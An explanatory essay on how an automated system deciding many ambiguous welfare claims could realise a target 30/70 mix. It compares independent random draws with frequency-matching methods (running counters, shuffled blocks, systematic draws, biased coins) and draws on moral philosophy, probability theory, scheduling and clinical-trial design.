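# Independent random draws or matched frequencies when an AI system makes many decisions

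## What are the two ways of choosing, and when does the question arise?

Many automated systems make the same kind of decision thousands of times, and some of them have to serve conflicting objectives. One way to handle the conflict is to take one option in a fixed share of cases and the other option in the rest. The system still has to decide each case individually, so its designers must also specify how it uses the share to make each choice. It can make a separate random draw for every case, or it can link its choices so that the totals match the intended shares.

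Suppose an AI system handles claims for a welfare benefit. Most claims are clear, but in some the evidence is ambiguous, perhaps because the payslips do not quite match the income on the form. In these cases the system can "pay now", which helps claimants in real need who may be behind with the rent, or "check first", which protects public money from mistaken or false claims. The agency that runs the system wants it to pay now in 30% of the ambiguous cases and check first in 70%. Assume that these cases are alike in everything that bears on the decision.

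The shares of 30% and 70% are the *target mix*. The *case probability* is the chance that a given claim gets a given option, judged without knowing any of the other choices. With *independent draws*, the system might generate a random number between 0 and 1 for each claim and pay now if the number is below 0.3; no other choice affects the result. Over 100 claims, it will pay about 30 immediately, but 25 or 36 would not be surprising. With *frequency matching*, the system deliberately links its choices so that the totals over a set of cases equal the target mix or nearly do. For instance, it might deal from a shuffled pack of three "pay now" cards and seven "check first" cards. The set of cases over which the frequencies have to match is the *window*, which is ten claims long in this example.

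### Why choose by proportions at all?

Most people would expect the system to work out which option is better and take it every time. The most developed philosophical case for doing something else starts from the idea that rightness comes in degrees. In *Ethics in the Gray Area* (2023), Martin Peterson defends what he calls the gradualist hypothesis, that some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong. This goes further than the common view that murder is more wrong than speeding, because both of those are entirely wrong. Peterson argues against binary theorists, who hold that every act with any moral status is either entirely right or entirely wrong.

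Peterson's example has three acts that affect two people, Alice and Bob. One act gives Alice 99 units of wellbeing and Bob 1, another gives them 50 and 49, and a third leaves both with nothing. The 99/1 act produces the most wellbeing and the third act produces perfect equality, so no act is best in both respects. Peterson suggests that someone who counts wellbeing and equality as separate considerations might call the 50/49 act right to degree 0.99 and each of the others right to about degree 0.5. All three acts are partly right, meaning that some of the relevant moral considerations support them and others oppose them. Paying an ambiguous claim at once is plausibly partly right, and so is checking it first.

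Peterson considers several rules for what a conscientious agent should do when every option is only partly right, including always taking the act that is most right. He settles on a probabilistic rule, under which a partly right act is rationally permissible if and only if the agent chooses it at random, with a probability that reflects its degree of rightness. If paying now were right to degree 0.3 and checking first to degree 0.7, the system should pay now with probability 0.3. He reasons that an agent who always performs the act with the higher degree behaves exactly as if there were no reason to choose the other, while randomising gives each consideration its due weight.

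Turning degrees into probabilities is harder than the 30/70 case suggests. The degrees in the Alice and Bob example add up to 1.99, and an agent who rescaled them would choose the act that leaves both people with nothing about one time in four, which is hard to accept. According to a review of Peterson's 2013 book *The Dimensions of Consequentialism*, his earlier account had the agent randomise by "moral force", the degree of rightness multiplied by the value at stake. The reviewer doubts that the degrees then make much difference. A man on a pier can console a child who has dropped her ice cream, or walk on and save one of two drowning swimmers. Consoling her may be right to a higher degree, but the value of a life far outweighs that difference, and the theory moves back towards ordinary consequentialism, on which one does what produces the most value.

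Peterson's remarks do not settle whether he has independent draws or matched totals in mind. Answering critics, he imagined a campus with two canteens, each better in some respect. Someone who eats there 200 days a year will go to each about 100 times. Either 200 coin tosses or strict alternation could produce that split. But he added that on any single day the person distributes her act over both canteens by being uncertain where she will eat until she walks in. Strict alternation fails this condition because she would know beforehand. Drawing from 200 shuffled cards, half for each canteen, would satisfy it for most of the year but fail at the end, when she could work out the last card from those already used. His account of the single occasion therefore fits independent draws better, although he was defending randomisation in general and did not need to compare methods.

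In a later chapter he declines to extend the probabilistic rule to courts, because he thinks judges should follow precedent so that like cases receive like treatment. The benefit office decides claims under a statute, which makes it closer to a court than to a diner choosing a canteen, so it cannot simply adopt his rule.

Proportions can also come from uncertainty about morality itself. In the sortition model, an agent draws a moral theory at random, with probability equal to her credence in it (her degree of confidence that it is true), and acts on it. With 20% credence in Kantian ethics, 30% in virtue ethics and 50% in utilitarianism, she would act as a Kantian in about a fifth of her decisions. An agency that was 30% confident that urgent need comes first, and 70% confident that its duty to taxpayers does, would arrive at the target mix of the running example. Advocates of the model describe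 it both as following a theory in a given percentage of cases and as drawing it with a given probability, which are different instructions for a system that has to carry them out.

The model is attractive because it doesn't require comparing the stakes of rival theories on a common scale, and because a theory in which the agent has little credence cannot dominate her decisions by assigning enormous value to one outcome. However, the draw may select a theory that rates the options almost equally when every other theory rates one of them far worse. Frequent switching is also risky, because an agent who keeps reversing earlier decisions can end up worse off by the standards of every theory she takes seriously.

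The main alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. This rule weights how good or bad each option would be under each theory by the credence in that theory, then picks the option with the highest total. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, calls it the most popular rule for decisions under moral uncertainty. She imagines an AI system that is evenly divided on whether two people must give their holiday money to charity. If neglecting such a duty would be very bad and giving without one only mildly bad, the system might decide that they should give, to be safe. It would decide the same way every time, so no target mix would arise.

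### Should the system not just take the better option?

This is the main objection to the whole practice, and it has a standard form in decision theory. Icard, in *Why Be Random?* (2021), asks whether a driver at an empty crossing, who would like to ignore the stop sign but fears a fine, should ever decide by tossing a coin. On the standard Bayesian view, a rational agent maximises expected value, so the toss is permissible only if stopping and driving on look equally good. Otherwise the driver should choose the better one.

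In the running example, suppose that checking first would be correct for 70% of the ambiguous claims and paying now for the other 30%, and that the system cannot tell which claims are which. If it always checks, it is correct 70% of the time. If it pays now in 30% of cases, it is correct with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so mixing leads on average to 12 more wrong decisions per hundred. Frequency matching does not help, because a shuffled card carries no more information about the claim than a random number does.

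Howard-Snyder (2015), in *Degrees and Dimensions of Rightness*, argues the point with a moral example. She accepts that rightness has degrees, but holds that anyone who does the best they can has acted entirely rightly. In her example, Joe is driving to meet a friend for lunch, as he promised, when he hits a child through no fault of his own. The child will die without help. On Peterson's view, as she reads it, Joe should toss a heavily weighted coin between helping the child and keeping his appointment, which she calls "crazy advice".

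She is surely right about Joe. But she chose a case in which one consideration far outweighs the other, and she explicitly sets aside conflicts where the two are roughly equal. Her example refutes the rule that every partly right act must get some chance of being chosen. It doesn't settle whether proportions make sense when the considerations are closer in weight, as they may be with an ambiguous claim.

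One reply to the objection is that there may be no best option. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) examines AI agents that pursue several objectives at once and can therefore face incommensurable options, where neither is better than the other but they are not equal. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. If paying now and checking first were equal, paying now with a slightly kinder letter would be better than checking first. If it is not better, the two were never equal. Wang argues that systems that add up their objectives with fixed weights cannot represent incommensurability, because comparing single totals always makes one option better or the two equal.

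If the two options are incommensurable, neither is better, so the system can't be faulted for passing over the better one. But this doesn't explain why the number should be 30, because the system may pick either option and could just as well pick "check first" every time. Wang also thinks a coin toss suits minor choices, such as where to spend a holiday, much better than serious ones, where people expect an agent to deliberate.

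For an actual agency, the stronger reply is probably that some of what it cares about depends on the whole run of decisions. If it checks every ambiguous claim, it never learns what would have happened had it paid at once, and claimants in urgent need always wait. If it pays every ambiguous claim, dishonest claimants soon learn to make their claims ambiguous. The abstract of *Why Be Random?* lists game theory, experimental design and machine learning among the disciplines in which people have offered reasons for acting at random, and these reasons have little to do with degrees of rightness. The agency can then still maximise by choosing the best policy for the whole run, which may be a mixture. If no such concerns apply and one option is better on the only measure that matters, the objection succeeds and the system should drop the target mix.

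### The same chances, different patterns

Even if the agency has good grounds for its mix, it still has not told the system what to do. The smallest example has two claims and a target mix of 50/50, so each claim has a case probability of one half for "pay now". The system could toss a coin for each claim, toss one coin and treat both claims alike, or toss one coin for the first claim and give the second the opposite decision. The table gives the probability of each outcome.

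| Joint pattern | Pay both now | Pay only the first now | Pay only the second now | Check both first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Always equal | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Always opposite | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In every row, each claim gets "pay now" with probability one half (the sum of the first two columns for the first claim, and of the first and third for the second). A claimant who knew only her own chances could not tell which coin procedure the office was using. But the office pays exactly one of the two claims immediately every time with opposite choices, never with equal choices, and half the time with independent draws.

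These are three points on a continuous scale. Let *c* be the probability that the system pays both claims now. Each claim has probability 1/2 of being paid now, so the chance of paying only the first is 1/2 − *c*, as is the chance of paying only the second, and the chance of checking both is *c*. Any value of *c* from 0 to 1/2 is consistent with these case probabilities, so somebody has to choose one.

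With the 30/70 mix, *c* can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.3, and independent draws put it at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The choices can no longer always be opposite, because even if the system never pays both claims (*c* = 0), it pays exactly one with probability 0.6 and checks both with probability 0.4. With thousands of claims there are far more possible patterns, but the question is still which joint pattern the system should follow, given the case probabilities.

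### Two aims that are easy to confuse

"Pay now in 30% of cases" can mean that each claim should have a 30% chance of prompt payment, or that 30 of every 100 claims should be paid promptly. A system can achieve either without the other. Suppose it makes one draw each morning and, with probability 0.3, pays every ambiguous claim that day, and otherwise checks them all. Each claim then has a 30% chance of prompt payment, but each day's claims are either all paid or all checked. If the system instead pays the first 30 claims in each hundred and checks the rest, the totals are exactly right, but the 31st claimant has no chance of prompt payment.

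Peterson's rule concerns the chance behind each act, while an agency with enough staff for 70 checks a day cares about the total. People who hold lotteries for fairness usually care about each individual's chance, and a fixed budget usually limits the total. Before arguing about the method, it helps to ask whether a target mix is meant to set individual chances or totals.

The pack of ten cards achieves both aims, but the chances change as the system draws cards. Before anyone sees a card, each of the ten claims has a 30% chance of "pay now", and the totals are certain to be three and seven. Once the system has used its three "pay now" cards, perhaps on the first four claims, the remaining claimants in that window are certain to wait, and anyone who has watched the earlier decisions knows it. With independent draws, each claim keeps its 30% chance whatever happened before, but the totals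 can vary from one window to the next.

Little has been written directly about this trade-off for AI systems with conflicting objectives. The philosophers above argue mainly about whether to randomise, and much less about how one draw should relate to the next. The evidence has to come from neighbouring fields, and it transfers unevenly. Results from probability theory apply exactly, provided the draws are independent or linked as described. Computer scientists who study scheduling have worked out how to share a processor in fixed proportions, but a computing task isn't wronged by waiting. Clinical researchers want both chance and balance when they assign patients to treatments, but their purpose is to compare the treatments, and the trial ends. Game theory and mechanism design (the study of rules for people who act strategically) cover what happens when claimants try to exploit the pattern,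 usually assuming that they reason well. Field data on human judges may show people linking successive decisions unintentionally, whereas frequency matching is deliberate. Tests of language models are the closest to the running example in one respect, since they measure whether an AI system can produce a 30/70 mix at all, though mostly in tasks much simpler than judging a claim.

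## How far do independent draws stray from the target mix?

If the system draws separately for every claim, the share it pays immediately will usually differ from 30%. Probability theory gives the exact size of the typical difference, which depends heavily on the number of claims.

Each claim scores 1 if the system pays now and 0 if it checks first. If the system pays now with probability *p*, the mean score is *p*. The score is 1 − *p* above the mean with probability *p*, and *p* below it with probability 1 − *p*. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.21 when *p* = 0.3.

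The variance of a total is the sum of the variances of the single claims plus a term for every pair. That term is positive if the two claims tend to get the same option and negative if they tend to get different ones. With independent draws every pair term is zero, so the number of prompt payments among *n* claims has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Frequency matching makes the pair terms negative, and they cancel most or all of that variance. The share is the count divided by *n*, so with independent draws its standard deviation, the square root of its variance, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In large sets the share lands within one standard deviation of the target about two-thirds of the time, and within two about 95% of the time.

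| Ambiguous claims | Expected prompt payments | Standard deviation in claims | Standard deviation of the share, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.4 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 30 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 46 | 0.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 458 | 0.046 |

With 100 times as many claims, the typical miss is ten times larger as a number of claims but ten times smaller as a share. Abraham de Moivre published this square-root rule in 1730, and Wainer's *The Most Dangerous Equation* describes the damage done by ignoring it. Setting the same tolerance for groups of every size is one way to ignore it. If the agency required the share to stay within one percentage point of 30%, independent draws would fail this requirement about three times in four with 100 claims, about 3% of the time with 10,000, and practically never with a million.

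Computer scientists met the same problem when they used lotteries to divide a processor's time. In lottery scheduling, the computer draws a ticket for each short slice of time, and a program with more tickets wins more often. *Scheduling*, a textbook chapter by Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2020), gives an example in which two programs should split the time 75/25 but split the first 20 slices 80/20. This 5-point miss is small, since the standard deviation for 20 slices is nearly 10 points. *CPU scheduling*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, simulates a lottery with the same 7:3 ratio as the running example and finds that the average error grows with the square root of the number of draws. This evidence applies fully to claims because the arithmetic is the same.

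With a million claims, the total will fall within about 900 of the intended 300,000 in 95% of cases, which puts the share between 29.91% and 30.09%. Probably no agency could justify choosing 30% over 30.1%. Moving the target by one percentage point would change 10,000 decisions, far more than random variation is likely to change. If only the overall mix of a very large system matters, independent draws are enough to achieve it, and frequency matching needs some other justification.

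### Where the gap survives

Some decisions are rare. Suppose the agency sets a separate 30/70 mix for ambiguous claims from families facing eviction, and receives ten of them a year. With independent draws, the system will make exactly three prompt payments in only 27% of years. It will make five or more in about 15% of years, and none in nearly 3%. The share of prompt payments would probably be close to 30% over 1,000 such claims, but the agency would take a century to receive that many.

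Even a busy office can exceed its capacity over short periods. If it receives 100 ambiguous claims a day and has enough staff for 70 checks, a system using independent draws orders more than 70 checks on about 46% of days. The average excess over all days is just under two checks. Room for 80 checks would cut the overruns to fewer than one day in a hundred, so the agency could largely avoid the problem by paying for some spare capacity.

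Matching the shares each day would remove these overruns only if exactly 100 claims came in every day. If claims arrive independently at an average of 100 a day, their daily number has a standard deviation of about 10. The daily number of checks then has a standard deviation of 8.4 with independent draws and still about 7 with perfect matching. Most of the variation comes from the arrivals, so no method of choosing between the two options can remove it.

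Small subgroups are the third case, and a large system has many of them. Suppose the agency breaks its million claims down by district and month into 10,000 subgroups of 100 claims. Each subgroup's share has a standard deviation of 4.58 points, and among so many subgroups a few will be far from the target. Chen and Tyler (1999) approximate the expected maximum of *n* draws from a normal distribution as the value that a single draw stays below with probability 0.5264^(1/*n*). For 10,000 draws, this is about 3.83 standard deviations above the mean. The most favoured subgroup should therefore be about 17.6 points above the target, with nearly 48% of its claimants paid at once.

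Under independent draws the count follows a binomial distribution, which the normal curve only approximates. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, report that the error in any cumulative probability is at most 0.7915 divided by the standard deviation of the count. For 100 claims that allows an error of 0.17, which is too loose a bound for events that happen once in 10,000 subgroups. But an exact calculation gives much the same answer as the normal curve. On average the highest subgroup has about 48 prompt payments per hundred and the lowest about 14, and around 375 of the 10,000 subgroups miss the target by ten points or more.

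If the subgroups differ in size, the small ones will cluster at both ends of any ranking. Statistics Done Wrong's *Stopping rules and regression to the mean* illustrates this with simulated school test scores, where the best and worst schools are both small because an average over few pupils varies more. An auditor who ranks benefit offices by their share of prompt payments will also find small offices at both ends, and may look for a lenient manager or a biased system when there is neither. The agency should expect to see unlucky subgroups in its statistics, though whether the claimants in them have a grievance is a separate question.

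### Long runs of one option

Independent draws also produce longer runs of the same choice than most people expect. *Long Run Predictions* (Schilling, 1994) explains how to estimate the longest. A million claims include about 300,000 prompt payments, and a run of checks can start after any of them. The chance that at least *R* checks follow is 0.7^*R*, so the expected number of runs that long is 300,000 × 0.7^*R*. This falls to one when *R* is about 35, which is a reasonable guess at the length of the longest run.

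Gordon, Schilling and Waterman (1986), in *An Extreme Value Theory for Long Head Runs*, derived a more precise formula for the average length of the longest run. If the option has probability *p*, the average is approximately ln(*n*(1 − *p*))/ln(1/*p*) + 0.577/ln(1/*p*) − 1/2. In the running example it gives these values:

| Claims | Longest run of "check first" | Longest run of "pay now" |
|---|---|---|
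| 100 | 10.7 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 23.6 | 7.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 36.5 | 11.2 |

The length grows very slowly with the number of claims, and its spread hardly changes. For "check first", the standard deviation is about 3.6 at every size in the table.

A caseworker who sees 36 checks in a row will probably report a fault. Schilling describes a 1992 recount in Los Angeles in which long runs of ballots for one candidate raised the question of sabotage. In one precinct of 252 ballots, the candidate had 51.6% of the votes and a longest run of eight, compared with the 7.3 expected from the simple formula. He also notes that people who try to make up a random-looking series of coin tosses rarely include more than four or five heads in a row. It would help an agency that uses independent draws to calculate the expected run lengths in advance, so that its staff can tell a broken generator from a working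 one.

### Claims with different case probabilities

So far every ambiguous claim has had the same 30% chance. The agency might prefer to give claims with nearly complete evidence a higher chance, while keeping the average at 30%. If claim *i* has case probability *pᵢ* and the draws are still independent, the variance of the count is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). Tang and Tang write this variance as *n* times *p̄*(1 − *p̄*), where *p̄* is the average probability, minus the sum of the squared differences between each *pᵢ* and *p̄*. This form is easier to compare with the variance when all the probabilities are equal.

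The subtracted part is never negative, so unequal probabilities can only reduce the variance. If 50 claims have a 10% chance and 50 have a 50% chance, the average is still 30%, but the variance of the count is 21 − 100 × 0.04 = 17, and the standard deviation falls from 4.6 claims to 4.1. At the extreme, 30 claims are certain to be "pay now" and 70 are certain to be "check first", so the total never varies.

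In 1956 Wassily Hoeffding proved a stronger result, that by several criteria the count is most spread out when all the probabilities are equal (*Remembering Wassily Hoeffding*, 2009). In particular, if the penalty for a miss is a convex function of the count (one that curves upwards, like the square of the miss), equal probabilities give the highest expected penalty. The first table in this section is therefore a worst case for independent draws with an average probability of 30%.

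This worst case holds only if the probabilities are fixed in advance. Suppose a software update shifts every claim to either 25% or 35%, and nobody knows which. The average chance is still 30%, but all the claims now move together, so the pair terms are positive. For a million claims, the standard deviation of the share is then about 5 points instead of 0.046, and adding more claims won't reduce it. In a large system, such an unnoticed shift can move the mix much further from its target than random variation in the draws would.

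### When does a miss cost anything?

Missing the target mix matters only if it leaves someone worse off. Suppose each prompt payment brings a fixed benefit and each check saves a fixed amount of public money, whatever happens to the other claims. Total value is then linear in the share of claims paid promptly, so making 36 prompt payments instead of 30 changes the total by the same amount as making 24, but in the opposite direction. These differences cancel on average, so the expected loss from independent draws is zero at every sample size.

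But if value is linear, every extra prompt payment adds the same net amount, which brings back the objection that the system should always take the better option. An agency that values only totals and prefers 30% to every other share must therefore value those totals non-linearly. An agency that chose its mix to give each claimant a chance, or to keep dishonest claimants guessing, may have no such preference, and then it loses nothing if the total misses the target.

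Value is often concave, meaning that the curve bends downwards and each further step in one direction brings less than the last. Near the target, such a curve drops below a straight line by about half its curvature times the square of the miss. The average squared miss is the variance, so the expected loss is approximately

½ × |*V*″(*p*)| × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*,

where *V* is the value as a function of the share and *V*″ its second derivative, or curvature.

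Suppose that missing the target by ten points in a set of 100 claims does £1,000 of harm, and that the harm grows with the square of the miss. The expected loss from independent draws is then £210 per set. If the agency cares about the share in each of its 10,000 subgroups separately, the expected loss is £2.1 million a year. If it cares only about the share over the whole million, and a ten-point miss there would do 10,000 times as much harm (£10 million), the expected loss is £210 a year. The draws are the same in both cases, but the expected loss depends on the size of the set over which the agency wants the share to be right.

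The formula assumes a smooth curve, but staff limits create a kink because losses begin with the 71st check the system orders. The expected excess is then roughly 0.4 standard deviations. As a share of the claims, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* rather than 1/*n*, so the losses from independent draws fall more slowly as the number of claims grows.

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, who train agents to pursue several goals at once, have a name for each way of valuing totals. Under *scalarised expected returns*, the designer averages the results on each goal over many runs and then values that average. Under *expected scalarised returns*, the designer values the results of each run and then averages those values. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that the two criteria lead to the same policies when value is linear.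 When it isn't, they can rank policies very differently. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy has a 50% higher expected return than another on both goals, yet is worth nothing in any single run.

The benefit office shows the same effect if we suppose that the value is the share paid at once multiplied by the share checked, which is zero if either aim gets nothing. The expected shares are 30% and 70% under both methods, so valuing those averages gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for both. With independent draws, valuing the realised shares gives 0.21 × (1 − 1/*n*) on average, where *n* is the number of claims. That is zero for a single claim, 0.189 for ten and 0.208 for a hundred. The shuffled pack of ten cards gives 0.21 every time. According to the *Practical Guide*, the first criterion, valuing the averages, is more common in the field,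 so a designer who follows standard practice would see no difference between independent draws and frequency matching.

The *Survey* recommends valuing the average when the same user runs a policy many times and the results accumulate, and valuing each run when there are few runs or each one serves a different user. An agency may need to do both. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, argue that a single problem can have non-linear effects at several timescales. They simulated three workers sharing three tasks that involve toxic substances. When the software optimised each worker's monthly total, it rotated the tasks and kept everyone near the monthly limit, but some daily doses were too high. When it optimised the long-run average, it protected two workers and overexposed the third. When it optimised only for the daily dose, it mostly left people in the tasks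 that suited their skills.

This small demonstration used three random seeds and a different algorithm for each criterion, so some of the contrast may come from the algorithms. The distinction does not depend on the experiment, and it fits the benefit office well. Public spending may depend on the share over a year, and the queue for checks on the share over a day. Each claimant bears the hardship of their own wait, and if the agency simply adds up that hardship, only the case probabilities affect the expected total. Matching would then leave expected hardship unchanged and barely affect the yearly budget, but it could still shorten the daily queue.

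## How can choices be linked so that the frequencies come out right?

Four basic methods of linking choices are in use. They differ in how closely they keep the total to its target and in whether each claim keeps its 30% chance. To compare them, suppose ten ambiguous claims arrive one after another and the system's random number generator produces 0.62, 0.18, 0.24, 0.81, 0.09, 0.45, 0.22, 0.93, 0.54 and 0.07. Five of these numbers are below 0.3, so independent draws lead to five prompt payments. The table shows the other methods' results for the same claims, using the same random numbers where a method needs them.

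| Method | Claims it pays now | Prompt payments |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 2, 3, 5, 7, 10 | 5 |
| Running counter | 2, 6, 9 | 3 |
| Shuffled block | 2, 3, 5 | 3 |
| Systematic draw | 2, 5, 8 | 3 |
| Correcting coin | 2, 3, 5, 10 | 4 |

### The running counter

A *running counter* is a record of past choices that the system consults before the next one. In its simplest form, the system always picks the option that is furthest behind its target. For claim number *i*, the system calculates how far "pay now" is behind by subtracting the number of prompt payments so far from 0.3 × *i*. "Check first" is behind by one minus that amount, so the system pays now whenever the amount is above 0.5.

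The result is 0.3 for claim 1, so the system checks it, and 0.6 for claim 2, so the system pays. Claims 3 and 4 give −0.1 and 0.2, so it checks both. Claim 5 gives exactly 0.5, a tie, which the system breaks in this example by checking. The results for claims 6 and 9 are 0.8 and 0.7, so it pays both. After ten claims the system has made exactly three prompt payments, and the pattern starts again.

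The total is never more than half a claim from the target, however many claims the system handles, and the system needs to store only two whole numbers. But this method doesn't preserve the probability for each case, since claim 2 is certain to be paid and claim 1 is certain to wait. A claimant who doesn't know her place in the queue has a 30% chance only if the order of arrival is random.

Computer scientists worked out the properties of such counters when they looked for an alternative to lottery scheduling, which draws a ticket for every slice of processor time. In *Stride Scheduling*, Waldspurger and Weihl (1995) give each program a *stride*, a step length inversely proportional to its number of tickets. The computer gives the next slice to the program with the lowest position, then moves that program forward by one stride. With three tickets for "pay now" and seven for "check first",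 the strides could be 7 and 3, and each option starts one stride from zero. "Check first" gets the first two claims, moving from 3 to 6 and then to 9. "Pay now" is then lowest, at 7, and gets the third claim. The system immediately pays claims 3, 6 and 9. The pattern differs slightly from the one in the table because stride scheduling measures differently how far behind an option is, but the total is again three in ten.

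In the memo's simulation of a 7:3 ratio, the error never exceeded one slice and returned to zero after every ten slices. Under a lottery, the error grows with the square root of the number of slices. Over a million slices, the program with the smaller share never waited longer than 4 slices for its next turn, compared with 39 under the lottery. Waldspurger and Weihl also changed one program's tickets at random every other slice, which kept changing the intended ratio, and the error still stayed within one slice. These results also apply to the totals for benefit claims, but always being third in line might harm a claimant, though it doesn't harm a computer program.

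The bound of one slice applies to any pair of programs, and with many programs the errors can add up. Waldspurger and Weihl give the example of 101 programs, one with 100 tickets and the others with one each. The large program should get every other slice, but the basic algorithm gives it the first 100 in a row. It should have had 50 by then, so its error is 50 slices. In general, this error can be on the order of the number of programs.

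They fix this by arranging the programs in a binary tree. The algorithm first chooses between two large groups, then between the two halves of the chosen group, and so on until it reaches a single program. Each choice has only two options, so it adds an error of at most one. The total error therefore cannot exceed the number of levels in the tree, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of programs. In simulations of the 101 programs, the largest error fell from 50 to 4.5. An agency that chooses only between "pay now" and "check first" doesn't need the tree, but it might if it had one common option and a hundred rare ones, such as specialist checks for particular kinds of evidence.

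### Shuffled blocks

The pack of ten cards is a *shuffled block*, a fixed list that holds each option in the target proportion, in random order. Equivalently, instead of shuffling in advance, the system can draw a card at random for each claim without replacing it. The chance of "pay now" is then the number of "pay now" cards left divided by the total number of cards left.

In the example, the chance of paying now is 3/10 for claim 1, and the system checks it. The chance is 3/9 for claim 2 and 2/8 for claim 3, and the system pays both. It is 1/7 for claim 4, which the system checks. The chance is 1/6 for claim 5, and the system pays because the random number, 0.09, is below that. No "pay now" cards are left, so claims 6 to 10 have to wait.

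Shuffled blocks leave each case's probability unchanged and make the total exactly right at the end of each block, but the system has to store how many cards of each kind remain. The total can drift within a block. If the three "pay now" cards come first, the system has made three prompt payments when the expected number is 0.9, an error of 2.1. For a block of *B* cards and a case probability of *p*, the largest possible error is *p*(1 − *p*)*B*, which is 21 for a block of 100 with *p* = 0.3.

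The agency cannot always choose a small block. A 30/70 mix fits into ten cards, but a 31/69 mix needs a hundred. Halfway through a block of 100, the number of prompt payments has a standard deviation of 2.3, compared with 3.2 for 50 independent draws, so the block has removed less than a third of the typical error. Kuznetsova and Tymofyeyev, in *Expanding Brick Tunnel Randomization to Allow for Larger Imbalance in Treatment Totals*, raise the same concern about clinical trials, where shuffled blocks are the standard way to assign patients to treatments. When a trial's ratio requires a large block, the groups can drift well away from that ratio partway through the block.

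### The systematic draw

The *systematic draw* uses one random number for the whole series. The system draws a starting number between 0 and 1, adds the case probability of each claim as it arrives, and pays now whenever the sum reaches or passes a whole number. If the starting number is 0.62, claim 1 brings the sum to 0.92 and claim 2 brings it to 1.22, so the system pays claim 2 now. It also pays claims 5 and 8 now, because the sum passes 2 at claim 5 and passes 3 at claim 8.

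Each claim gets "pay now" for a range of starting numbers exactly as wide as its case probability, so the method keeps every case probability. After any number of claims, the number of prompt payments is the expected number rounded either down or up. With seven claims the expected number is 2.1, and the system makes two prompt payments with probability 0.9 and three with probability 0.1. The system only has to store the fractional part of the current sum.

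The running counter is a systematic draw with a fixed start instead of a random one. A systematic draw that starts anywhere from 0.4 up to 0.5 pays claims 2, 6 and 9, the same claims the counter paid. An agency that already has a counter can therefore restore the case probabilities by starting it at a random point.

The method also works when the probabilities differ. If the claims alternate between a 10% and a 50% chance of prompt payment, the sum goes from 0.62 to 0.72, 1.22, 1.32, 1.82 and so on, and the system pays claims 2, 6 and 8 promptly, which is still exactly three in ten.

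The weakness is that one random number determines every choice. If each claim has a three-in-ten chance of being paid, claims 1 and 11 always get the same option, as do claims 2 and 12. Suppose that ten district offices send in their claims in strict rotation. Three offices would have all their ambiguous claims paid and the other seven would have none paid, although the overall total would be exactly three in ten. Drawing a new starting number after every ten claims solves this problem and keeps the total the same. But the starting number can produce only ten different patterns within each window of ten claims, while a shuffled block can produce 120.

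Waldspurger (1995) developed much the same method for computer scheduling in *Lottery and Stride Scheduling*. In his *multi-winner lottery*, the computer draws one ticket at random and picks the other winners at equal intervals from it along the row of tickets. With ten winners per round, a program that holds 30% of the tickets gets exactly three slices of processor time. If the shares change in the middle of a round, the computer abandons the round and draws again, so if they change after every slice, the method becomes an ordinary lottery. Adding up case probabilities avoids this problem because each claim adds its own probability to a running total, which doesn't restart when the probabilities change.

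### The correcting coin

A correcting coin leaves every choice to chance but raises the odds of the option that has been chosen too rarely. Suppose that before each claim the system calculates its shortfall in prompt payments, which is 0.3 times the number of earlier claims, minus the number of prompt payments it has made. It then pays the claim promptly with a probability of 30%, plus ten percentage points for every payment it is short. If it has made too many prompt payments, the shortfall is negative and the probability falls below 30%.

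In the example, the system has made two prompt payments after three claims, when 0.9 were due. The shortfall is −1.1, so claim 4 has a 19% chance of prompt payment. By claim 7 the chance is 18%, so the random number 0.22, which led to a payment under independent draws, now leads to a check. The system ends with four payments when three were due, so claim 11 will have a 20% chance.

This coin keeps the case probabilities because the average shortfall, judged in advance, is zero. The average correction is therefore also zero, and each claim's chance averages 30%. This fails only when the formula gives a chance below 0% or above 100%, which rarely happens because the correction is so small. The 0% and 100% limits also keep the system from ever getting more than 3.7 payments ahead or 7.3 behind.

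The typical error settles at a fixed size. If the correction adds *k* to the chance for each missing payment, the standard deviation of the total approaches √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(2*k*)), again ignoring the limits. With *k* = 0.1, this is about one claim, even after a million claims. The system stores the same two numbers as it does with a running counter.

The best-known correcting coin comes from a 1971 paper by Bradley Efron on clinical trials in which patients arrive one at a time and half should get each treatment. The researcher tosses a fair coin when the two groups are equal, and otherwise assigns the next patient to the smaller group with a fixed probability *p*, however far behind it is (Markaryan and Rosenberger, *Exact properties of Efron's biased coin randomization procedure*, 2010). *Selecting a Biased-Coin Design* (2014) reports that Efron favoured *p* = 2/3, which an ordinary die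 can produce. Setting *p* to 1/2 gives independent draws, and setting it to 1 gives a running counter that breaks ties at random.

Even a fixed bias is enough to stop the error from growing. Markaryan and Rosenberger calculate the exact variance of the difference between the two group sizes. For *p* = 0.7, it is 3.04 after both 50 and 200 patients. With fair coin tosses, it would equal the number of patients and would rise from 50 to 200. However, *Design Stability in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) notes that the chance of treatment under Efron's coin keeps switching between its high and low values, so it never settles at one half.

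*The Adaptive Biased Coin Design for Sequential Experiments* (Wei, 1978) proposed a coin that forces balance in a small trial and approaches independent draws as the trial grows. Markaryan and Rosenberger point out that the variance then again grows in proportion to the number of patients. That may suit a trial, where a difference of 20 patients hardly matters once there are several thousand, but it would not suit an agency with a fixed number of staff.

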